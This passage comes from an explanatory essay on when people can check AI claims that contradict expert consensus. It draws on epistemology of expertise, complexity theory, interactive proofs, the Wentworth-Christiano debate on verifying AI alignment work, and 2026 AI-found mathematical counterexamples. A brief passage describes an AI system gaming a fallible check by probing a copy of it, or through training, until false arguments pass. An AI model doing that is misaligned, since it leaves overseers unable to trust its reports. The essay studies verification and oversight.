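# When an AI contradicts the experts: which of its claims can be checked more easily than they can be found

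## Finding a claim, checking it and trusting its source

AI systems now propose answers to questions in mathematics, medicine and economics that few people could answer themselves, and some of these answers contradict what specialists believe. A person who receives such an answer often cannot judge the reasoning behind it. This matters little when the answer itself is easy to test. But if testing the answer would take far more work than producing it did, the person has to judge it mostly by how sensible it sounds and how much they trust the system.

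Suppose an AI system states that 8,616,460,799 is the product of 89,681 and 96,079. The English logician and economist William Stanley Jevons printed this number in an 1874 book and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know its factors. Charles Busk found them in 1889. Finding the smaller factor by dividing by one prime after another takes nearly 8,700 divisions, while checking the AI's answer takes one long multiplication, which can be done on paper in a few minutes.

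Now suppose that the same system states that a diet most nutrition researchers advise against adds four years to the average life. The reader can understand this claim and may find the system's reasons convincing, but can't check it by multiplying numbers. To find out whether it is true, somebody would have to compare people who eat the diet with similar people who don't, until many of them had died.

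### Terms

*Generating* means producing a candidate answer, proof, explanation or recommendation. *Checking*, or verification, means establishing whether a given candidate is correct. The *verification gap* is the difference in effort between the two, and it is large when checking takes much less. Finding the factors of Jevons's number takes thousands of divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. The diet claim is harder to check than to generate, because the system can produce it in seconds but a research team may need decades to test it.

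The two factors are a *certificate*, information that comes with a claim and lets a checker confirm it with little work. Without them, it takes far more work to confirm by hand that 8,616,460,799 is not a prime number.

*AI dissent* is a claim by an AI system that contradicts what most relevant experts believe. A surprising answer to a question on which experts had no settled view is not dissent. Jevons's factors contradict nobody, but if mathematicians had believed the number was prime, multiplying the factors would have proved them wrong, however eminent they were.

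*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses almost the same phrase, "generation-verification gap", for a difference in a language model's accuracy, whereas the gap defined above is a difference in effort. For example, a model may do better when asked whether Paris is the capital of France than when asked what the capital of France is. The paper distinguishes this factual gap from a computational one, which it traces to the distinction between the complexity classes P and NP (roughly, problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly). It also describes an aesthetic gap, in which people recognise great prose that they could not write. The diet claim fits this scheme poorly, because the factual gap concerns facts that a model could have picked up from its training data, and on a point of dissent most of what experts have written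 supports the opposite view.

Experiments by Davidson and colleagues bear on whether a judge must be as capable as the system it judges. The team made up facts, such as cures for fictional diseases, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result about models that score answers using a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones by a fixed margin while its probability of generating a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that probability was negligible at the start, it can remain negligible, so a judge can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while still being almost unable to find a right one.

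### What checking is not

People find a claim plausible when it fits what they already believe, so experts will tend to find a dissenting claim implausible whether or not it is true. Plausibility also doesn't help with the factorisation, because 89,681 looks no more likely to be a factor than 89,683.

Understanding a claim is different from checking it. A reader can confirm the factors by multiplying them without learning how anyone found them. Conversely, a physician might understand every step of a proposed mechanism by which the diet would slow ageing, but the people who ate it might still live no longer than usual.

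In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice usually lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. For example, one expert may rebut every point her rival makes while the rival leaves hers unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that she has more expertise. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. This caution applies even more to language models, which can write fluently in support of both true and false claims.

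A reader who can check a claim directly doesn't need to trust its source. For example, they can check a proposed factorization of a number by multiplying the factors, whether those came from a number theorist, an AI system or a lucky guess.

### Why dissent starts from a low probability

Until someone checks it, a claim that contradicts most experts is probably false. Experts have seen evidence that others have not, so their agreement is evidence too, though its strength depends on how they came to agree.

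Goldman works this out with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. Y's agreement adds something to X's only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A guru's blind follower fails this condition, since he believes whatever the guru believes, true or false. Suppose each of ten experts is twice as likely to hold a belief if it is true as if it is false, and the odds that it is true start at 1 to 1. Their agreement raises the odds to 1,024 to 1 if all ten reached the belief independently, but only to 2 to 1 if nine of them copied the first. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because they have reason to criticise one another, and this is why a scientific consensus usually deserves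 weight.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady grants that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. He holds that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Neither philosopher thinks that counting experts settles a question, but exactly how much weight dependent opinions should get remains in dispute.

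A bias shared across a field also makes its consensus weaker evidence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Dissent from a consensus built mostly on pharmaceutical-sponsored studies would deserve a higher starting probability than dissent from one built on nonprofit-sponsored studies. The same reasoning applies to agreement among AI systems. Ten copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is more like that of the guru's followers than that of ten independent experts.

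If few of a system's dissenting claims are true, a check must reject nearly all the false ones before a claim that passes is likely to be true. Suppose that 5% of the dissenting claims are true and that the check passes 95% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 dissenting claims, 500 are true, and 475 of those pass. The number of false claims that pass depends on the *false-accept rate*, the share of false claims that the check lets through. If that rate is 1%, 95 of the 9,500 false claims pass, and the probability that a passing claim is true is 475/570, or about 83%. If the rate is 30%, 2,850 false claims pass, and the probability falls to 475/3,325, or about 14%.

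These inputs are illustrative, not measurements. The table shows what happens when they change, with the check still passing 95% of true claims.

| False-accept rate | Probability that a passed claim is true, if 5% of dissent is true | The same, if 1% of dissent is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% |
| 1% | 83% | 49% |
| 10% | 33% | 9% |
| 30% | 14% | 3% |

Making the check kinder to true claims barely helps. If it passed all of them, the 14% would become 15%.

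The share of correct verdicts is also a poor measure of a check. In the 5% case, rejecting all dissent unread gives the right verdict 95% of the time, while the check with a 30% false-accept rate gives it only 71% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best such trivial rule when they measure how well a model verifies. They also found that when they retrained their models on a changed answer to a question, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A checker with this fault couldn't settle a dispute between an AI system and the experts, because it would accept both claims.

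Running a weak check twice helps only if the second run does not repeat the first run's errors, the same condition Goldman sets for experts. Two checks with 30% false-accept rates and independent errors raise the 14% to about 35%. If the second check accepts exactly the same claims as the first, the figure stays at 14%.

For the factorisation, almost none of this matters. A wrong pair of factors could pass the check only if an arithmetic error happened to produce the right ten digits. If the chance of that is one in a billion, and the claim starts with a probability of one in a million, then it is about 99.9% likely to be true once it passes. With a check that good, even unanimous disagreement from the experts hardly affects the result.

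### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to a field of expertise and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the expertise, and a novice may be able to assess them. A novice may be unable to assess an esoteric statement because of its vocabulary, but some, like the diet claim, are beyond a novice's ability to assess even when they are easy to understand. Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up much of any expert's argument, so following the argument seldom helps a novice much.

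But a statement can change from one kind to the other. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. For ordinary people in 2000, the statement was esoteric, because they could only guess whether it was true. On the day itself, anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up.

Goldman appears to have picked the date at random. NASA predicts solar eclipses on 8 February, 4 August and 30 December 2130, but none in April. The example still works, because a passer-by in Santa Fe that day will be able to see that the statement is false as easily as she could have seen that it was true. A reader who rejects the date now because of NASA's list is trusting astronomers, while the passer-by will be checking the claim herself.

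In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen objects that simple predictions, such as that it will rain tomorrow, are not esoteric when someone makes them, just not yet verifiable. This seems right about the rain, and the same can be said of the eclipse, because the novice of 2000 already knew what observation would decide the matter. Nguyen prefers to ask whether a field has tests whose results non-experts can read. He calls fields with such tests "obvious" and fields without them "subtle". Car repair is obvious because anyone can see whether the car starts. Non-experts can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one relies on it. Nguyen trusts particle physics because nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work.

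Number theory is one of his candidates for a subtle field, because he cannot tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage. But a schoolchild can check the factorisation of Jevons's number, which is also number theory. Sorting an AI's disagreements with experts by field is therefore too coarse, since claims in the same field can range from ones anyone can check to ones almost nobody can.

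Goldman mainly uses statements that become exoteric to build up track records. Someone who repeatedly gives right answers before others can confirm them probably knows something the others don't, especially when there are too many possible answers for guessing to work. An AI system could earn trust the same way, and a good enough record would justify a starting probability well above 5%. But a record supports new claims only to the extent that they resemble the old ones, so a thousand correct factorisations are no evidence about diets. A record on diets would also be hard to compile, because time does not make the diet claim exoteric as it does the eclipse claim. When someone who ate the diet dies at 88, nobody can observe when that person would have died on a different one.

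The first question is which dissenting claims a less capable judge can check. The judge may be a person or a simpler program that could never have found the claim. Whether people accept a claim after it passes the check is a separate question.

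## What the NP analogy shows and where it stops

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, precisely defines the question of whether a judge can check an answer it could not find. People who expect humans to be able to check the work of more capable AI systems often cite the theory's best-known conjecture, P ≠ NP. The analogy works for a factorisation but fails in several ways for a claim about diet.

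### P, NP and certificates

In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a paper on factoring large numbers to the American Mathematical Society. According to Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician and popular writer, Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied two other numbers next to it, and sat down without having said a word. The results agreed:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

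Bell also reported that finding the factors had taken Cole "three years of Sundays". Bell liked a good story and may have embellished this one, but anyone can redo the multiplication. Multiplying the nine-digit factor by the twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Finding the factors takes far longer. Mathematicians knew that any factor of 2^67 − 1 had to be one more than a multiple of 134, but trying such numbers in order would have taken 1,445,580 divisions to reach the smaller factor, so Cole used further shortcuts.

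Cole's result agreed with expert opinion. Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as prime in 1644, but Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't, using a calculation that gives no factors. Anyone who doubted Lucas had to repeat that calculation until 1903, when they could multiply Cole's factors instead.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the right pair in a split second but has practically no chance of finding it. Cook points out that people tend to assume checking takes about as much work as finding, because they imagine retracing the steps.

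Complexity theorists look at how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. The table compares the work of multiplying two factors of equal length with that of dividing their product by every number up to its square root.

| Digits in the number | Single-digit multiplications to check the factors | Divisions to find them, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 billion |
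| 40 | 400 | 10^20 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10^50 |

Doubling the length quadruples the work of checking but squares the work of searching. Better search methods exist, though the work required by every published one for ordinary computers still grows faster than any fixed power of the length.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n digits. Theorists call this polynomial time and treat it as quick. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The yes-or-no version of factoring asks whether a number N has a factor between 1 and some limit, and such a factor is the certificate. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V such that

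the answer for input x is yes ⟺ some certificate w of polynomial length makes V accept the pair (x, w).

If the answer is yes, there is a certificate that V accepts, which theorists call completeness. If the answer is no, V rejects every possible certificate, however cleverly constructed. This is called soundness, and it means that V's false-accept rate is zero.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, even though their solutions can be checked quickly. In polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch, the share of theorists who believed it rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019. There is still no accepted proof either way, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for one since 2000.

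The conjecture matters less to AI dissent than its fame suggests, because it concerns the hardest inputs and how the work grows with input size. Even a proof of it wouldn't show that factoring is hard. Checking can also be usefully faster than solving for problems inside P. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) without multiplying them together. The checker multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the two matrices in turn, multiplies the same column by the claimed product, and compares the results. For matrices with n rows, this takes about n² steps, while the fastest known multiplication methods take about n^2.37. A wrong product passes one run with probability at most 1/2, and 20 runs with probability at most about one in a million.

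### Claims that nothing of a kind exists

Suppose an AI system claims that the 50 countries on a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A map coloured this way is a certificate for the claim. If the system claims instead that no such colouring exists, there are 3^50 (about 7 × 10^23) colourings to rule out, and there is no obvious short proof that none of them works. The question "Is this map impossible to colour this way?" belongs to *co-NP*, the class of problems whose *no* answers have quickly checkable certificates, which in this case are valid colourings.

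Most theorists expect that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that some of these problems have no certificate format that is always short when the answer is yes. A proof that NP and co-NP differ would also prove P ≠ NP, so this question is open too. A certificate can also exist without being obvious. Vaughan Pratt found short certificates for primes in 1975, even though confirming that a number has no factors besides 1 and itself seems to require an exhaustive search.

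How easily an AI system's dissent can be checked therefore depends on what the experts believe. If they believe a general rule, the system can refute it with a single exception. For example, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomial formulas, takes only routine algebra to test. If the experts believe that something exists, the system dissents by saying that it doesn't, and there may be no short proof of that.

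### Questioning a prover

A checker who can ask questions can confirm more than one who only reads a document. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited power.

Suppose a man can't taste any difference between two wines, but a sommelier tells him they differ. He can pour from one of the bottles out of her sight and ask her which it was. If she gets it right twenty times in a row, he can be nearly certain that the wines differ, though they still taste the same to him.

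Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same idea for graphs in the 1980s. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and the renaming is then a certificate. If they are not isomorphic, there is no obvious certificate, and for 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10^18 renamings to rule out. Suppose the prover claims that graphs G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. Each round goes as follows:

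1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. The checker renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs H came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the checker rejects the claim. If it is right, the checker starts another round with a new coin toss and a new renaming.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to only one of the graphs, so a prover with unlimited power can always tell which. If the claim is false, H is equally likely to have come from either graph, so even that prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives k rounds with probability (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20. A claim that started with a probability of 1% would be about 99.99% likely to be true after passing 20 rounds. The coin must stay secret, since a prover who could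 see it would pass every round.

Comparing graphs may not be truly hard, because Babai announced an algorithm in 2015 that is only somewhat slower than polynomial. But in 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a way to check counts, such as the number of ways to satisfy a long list of conditions, by questioning whoever claims to know the count (the prover). A small example is the single condition "x or y", where x and y are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The formula g = x + y − xy equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Adding up g over all four cases gives 3, the number of ways to satisfy the condition, so a prover who claims 4 is wrong.

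The checker first asks for the sum over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4 and sends, say, 2x + 1. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11 there and the true one gives 6, so the prover has to defend another false sum, this time over y alone. It sends 6 − y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The checker picks y = 2, where this formula gives 4, and computes g(5, 2) directly. The result is −3, so the checker rejects the claim.

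Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula passes a round only if the checker happens to pick the crossing point. With 50 variables, there are about 10^15 cases to count but only 50 rounds. The formulas are then curves, which can cross more than once, but the checker picks its numbers from such a large range that it will almost never pick a crossing point.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method and proved that *IP = PSPACE*. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time checker can question a prover and then, with high probability, accept a true yes answer and reject a false one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and co-NP, as well as questions such as whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.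 So a weak player could confirm a much stronger machine's claim that a position is won, without learning the winning strategy.

In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). It implies that anyone who has a certificate for a problem in NP can rewrite it in a longer format, still of polynomial length, that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. A purported proof of a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is at most about one in a million. The format works because it makes any error show up in many places. In an ordinary proof, an error can be confined to one line, and someone who reads 20 random lines of a 10,000-line proof will miss it 99.8% of the time.

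### From NP to AI dissent

To get from these results to the conclusion that a weak judge can check AI dissent, one needs four premises:

- The claim has an exact statement.
- A short certificate for it exists, or a short series of questions that does the same job.
- The AI system can produce the certificate or answer the questions.
- The check is sound even against a system that is trying to pass it.

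Cole's factorisation meets all four, but the claim that a certain diet adds four years to the average life has trouble with each.

To test the claim that a diet lengthens life, researchers would have to define whose lives it lengthens and what those people would otherwise eat. Those definitions would make the claim exact enough for a trial. But NP also requires a condition that a computer can test on a written input, and whether people live longer on a diet isn't a property of any text.

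Other claims fit the analogy even less well. Under AI safety researcher John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a commenter who appears to be Wentworth himself gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values. The buyer can't write down a formula that only the best refrigerator satisfies. If an AI system supplied a proof that one refrigerator was best, the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. The commenter concludes that this choice, like most real-world problems, is outside NP.

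Another commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. If the buyer could write down a scoring rule that was quick to compute, the problem would be in P, since a computer could score every refrigerator and pick the best. This seems right, because the buyer's difficulty is that nobody has specified what to compute, and a faster computer wouldn't help with that. The commenter contrasts this with counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, a well-defined problem whose answers theorists generally believe are hard to verify. That belief applies to written certificates. A checker who can question a prover can verify such counts by the method of Lund and colleagues.

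For the claim about the diet, the natural candidate for a certificate is the data from a trial. A statistician can confirm that the data support the stated result, but can't tell from the file alone whether the participants ate what it records. Someone would have to audit the trial or run another one, which might cost as much as the first. The comment about refrigerators makes the same point about a biology paper on how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right.

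Questioning the system doesn't help with the diet claim either, because nobody can prepare questions with known answers that a system could get right only if the claim were true. In the graph protocol, the checker tosses the coin and so knows the right answer to every question. The man with the two wines likewise knows which bottle he poured from.

A single example can settle some empirical claims, just as a single counterexample can refute a mathematical conjecture. If an AI system claims that a supposedly extinct frog lives in a certain valley, somebody can confirm it by going there and catching one. The diet claim is harder to check because no one person's life can settle it.

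**Producing the certificate.** The prover in an interactive proof has unlimited computing power, but an AI system doesn't, so it may be right and still be unable to produce a certificate. Mathematicians knew for 27 years that 2^67 − 1 was not prime before Cole found its factors. For the diet, even unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough, because a certificate would have to record deaths that haven't happened yet. If the system reached its conclusion by noticing a pattern across thousands of published studies, it can list them, but experts who know the same studies may have drawn the opposite conclusion.

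**Soundness.** The definition of NP requires that no purported proof of a false claim passes the check. Peer reviewers and AI judges offer no such guarantee. At best, someone has measured how often they accept ordinary wrong submissions. Suppose this false-accept rate is 1% and a system can test false arguments repeatedly on a copy of the check. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 arguments passes is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 30 rounds of the graph protocol, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about one in 3.6 million. A system can find false arguments that pass without intending to deceive anyone, because if its developers train it to produce answers that pass a check, training will favour false answers that pass along with true ones.

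### Wentworth's objection and the replies

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP can't show that checking is generally easier than finding, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He says people who think about P and NP come to feel that checking is easier, but they can conclude at most that it is easier than finding where checking is easy, which he considers much less impressive.

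His counterexample is about programs that halt, that is, eventually stop running. Such a program is easy to write, since one that prints a single word will do. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. If an algorithm H could do this, someone could write a program D that applies H to D's own text, then runs for ever if H predicts that D halts and halts if H predicts that it doesn't. H would be wrong about D in either case.

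Some commenters replied that Wentworth's example gives the writer and the checker different tasks. In P versus NP, the finder and the checker work on the same question, such as the factors of a given number. In Wentworth's example, the writer may choose any halting program, while the checker has to deal with every program that anyone could write. One commenter made a similar point with factoring. It is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but hard to tell whether someone else's number has exactly two. If its maker also supplies the primes, checking is easy. Similarly, the writer of a halting program can supply a proof that it halts. Wentworth's example therefore shows that an answer can be very hard to check on its own, but not that it stays hard to check when such evidence comes with it.

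Another commenter argued that, for a fixed problem, checking is never harder than finding if any valid method of checking is allowed, because the checker can always ignore the certificate and run the finder's algorithm. This is correct only if the algorithm gives right answers. A judge who ran the AI system again to check its claim about diet would be relying on the system whose reliability is in question.

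A more practical reply is that the judge can reject unclear cases and ask again. The commenter gives the example of someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one of 6.0000001 inches. Checking the height would take a very precise instrument, but the buyer could just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one.

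Asking for an answer that is easy to check works when many answers would do, as when a customer insists on code that is simple enough to review. It works less well for a dissenting claim about a fixed fact. A diet that added twenty years to the average life would need a much smaller trial than one that added four, but asking again can't make such a diet exist. A judge who rejects the four-year claim as unclear will reject it even if it is true.

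Asking again also doesn't protect the judge from answers that look clear but are wrong, and an adversary would look for such answers. The commenter with the sand pile replied that someone could then point out the mistake, and that mistakes are much easier to recognise than to discover. They asked for a counterexample, such as a program with a security hole that a judge would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed it out.

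An opponent in the same thread answered that a lack of known counterexamples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. The opponent added that juries are unreliable even though they hear lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. A third commenter thought juries might go wrong for other reasons, such as poor court instructions. The commenter with the sand pile replied that people can search for counterexamples, and had looked at some entries to a contest for C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. This commenter said laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Nobody in the exchange gave an example of a deceptive program that stayed convincing after a good explanation, or reported a systematic search for one.

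Some of these disputes can be settled when they are about software, because someone who can't explain a security hole to the judge can show that it exists by breaking into the system. But a successful attack is a certificate only for the claim that there is a hole. One participant asked what use an AI system that points out problems would be if nobody could trust it when it reported none. Its users could fix each hole it reported and still not know whether any were left. This is the difficulty with co-NP again, and it affects any AI system that reports that a plan or a medicine has no hidden dangers.

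### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth has a longer-running disagreement with Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They disagree about whether people can delegate to AI systems the research on keeping those systems aligned with human intentions. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, and that delegation therefore basically works. Wentworth doesn't claim that Christiano would put it that way.

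Wentworth writes that if he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have hidden faults for the same reason, and he puts the probability that Christiano is basically right on this point at approximately zero.

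Christiano's own statement is narrower than the view Wentworth ascribes to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls this probably wrong and writes that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". This is a comparison, so it can be true even when checking is still too hard for the judge. If a result takes a thousand years of work to find and fifty to check, checking is much easier, but few people will do it.

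The same post suggests that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy everywhere. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so a product's success won't show whether the problem is solved. He writes that on some of the most important questions, people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback from experience. A commenter under Wentworth's post takes Christiano to mean that evaluating work often takes less effort than doing it to the same standard. A refrigerator's hidden faults don't count against this claim, because a buyer who can't detect them would still do worse by building one.

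Christiano offers little argument for his claim beyond practical experience in research, and that experience comes from a selected sample. A participant in the thread on Wentworth's objection pointed out that people prefer problems whose solutions they can recognise, because these are easier to outsource and to make money from. Christiano also notes that researchers in many fields choose problems because they look tractable, whereas people took up alignment because it seemed important. Lasting disagreements between AI systems and experts will tend to be selected in the opposite way. If one multiplication can settle a dispute, somebody will soon do it, so the disputes that last will mostly be hard to check. Even if Christiano is right about most research, he could therefore be wrong about most of the AI dissent that people are still arguing over.

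## Mathematical counterexamples that overturned expert belief

In May and July 2026, AI systems disproved three conjectures that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. All three disproofs are counterexamples, but checking them took anything from a few minutes of arithmetic to a careful reading by specialists in algebraic number theory.

### A delivery network with seven points

A depot supplies several customers over a network of roads, some of which charge a toll for each unit carried. Planning is fairly easy if a customer's order can be split across several routes, and much harder if each order must follow one route. In 1999 Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved that a planner can always replace a split plan with an unsplit one without increasing any road's load by more than the size of the largest order. Goemans then conjectured that the planner can do this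 without raising the total cost.

The evidence that specialists believed the conjecture is indirect. *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (2025) calls it famous, and several teams had proved it for restricted kinds of orders or networks. *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* (2023) describes a stronger version that Sarah Morell and Martin Skutella had proposed, and people seldom strengthen a conjecture they expect to fail.

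On 22 July 2026, Dmitry Rybin, a recent PhD graduate, announced a counterexample on X and shared the conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro had produced it. Later papers cite the post and the transcript as the original record. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) print the full network in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*. The depot is s, the customers are t₁, t₂ and t₃, and the roads meet at junctions u, v and w. Each customer has one route with a toll and one without.

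| Customer | Order | Toll route | Toll per unit | Free route | Split plan (toll + free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 15 | s→t₁ | 2 | s→u→v→t₁ | 10 + 5 |
| t₂ | 10 | s→t₂ | 3 | s→u→v→w→t₂ | 6 + 4 |
| t₃ | 15 | s→u→t₃ | 2 | s→u→v→w→t₃ | 10 + 5 |

The split plan costs 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58. It puts 24 units on the road s→u, 14 on u→v and 9 on v→w. Since the largest order is 15, an unsplit plan may put at most 39, 29 and 24 units on these roads. That rules out sending any two orders by their free routes:

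- If t₁ and t₂ both go free, s→u carries 40 units, because t₃'s order uses that road on either route.
- If t₁ and t₃ both go free, u→v carries at least 30.
- If t₂ and t₃ both go free, v→w carries 25.

At least two orders must therefore take their toll routes. Sending an order by its toll route costs 30 (15 × 2 or 10 × 3), so every permitted unsplit plan costs at least 60, and the conjecture is false.

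A reader who has followed this has checked everything in the disproof except that the roads allow no other routes. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, checked that by computer within five days of the announcement. The program works out all six routes from the list of roads and tests all eight unsplit plans in exact arithmetic. Afrasyab notes that the disproof therefore no longer depends on the authority of the announcement. On 7 August, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, confirmed the disproof again with Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). A paper from the same month, *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026), simply mentions that Rybin had disproved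 the conjecture with the help of AI.

Finding the network took much more work. Rybin wrote four prompts, and the model reasoned for more than five hours. In the first round it reported testing 7,248 small networks and 378 larger random ones, none of which worked. Ge and colleagues calculate that even if someone already had the right road map and knew which roads should charge tolls, only about one part in 1.2 million of the possible order sizes, splits and tolls would give a counterexample.

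### Three points that go to the same place

The Jacobian conjecture is older and far better known. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point such as (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map is the factor by which the map scales volumes near a given point, with a minus sign if it also turns shapes into their mirror images. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed locally.

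A map can be reversible near every point and still send two distant points to the same place. The exponential function on the complex numbers does this. Its derivative is never zero, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that polynomial maps can't do this. If the determinant of a polynomial map's matrix of partial derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map should have an inverse that also consists of polynomials. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant derivative is a straight line.

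In 1998 Stephen Smale put the Jacobian conjecture on his list of mathematical problems for the next century. Zucker, in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, attributes part of its fame to the many claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. Those attempts suggest that many mathematicians expected it to be true, but there was some reason for doubt. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) mentions that Sergey Pinchuk had already refuted a related statement about real numbers in 1994. That statement lets the determinant vary as long as it never reaches zero.

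On 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Meng and Yang (2026), in *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*, shorten it by writing u for 1 + xy. The map takes (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

F₁ = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

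F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it would have an inverse if the Jacobian conjecture were true. But it has no inverse, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so u is −1/2 and 4 + 3xy is also −1/2, while y² is 9/4. Then

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

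F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

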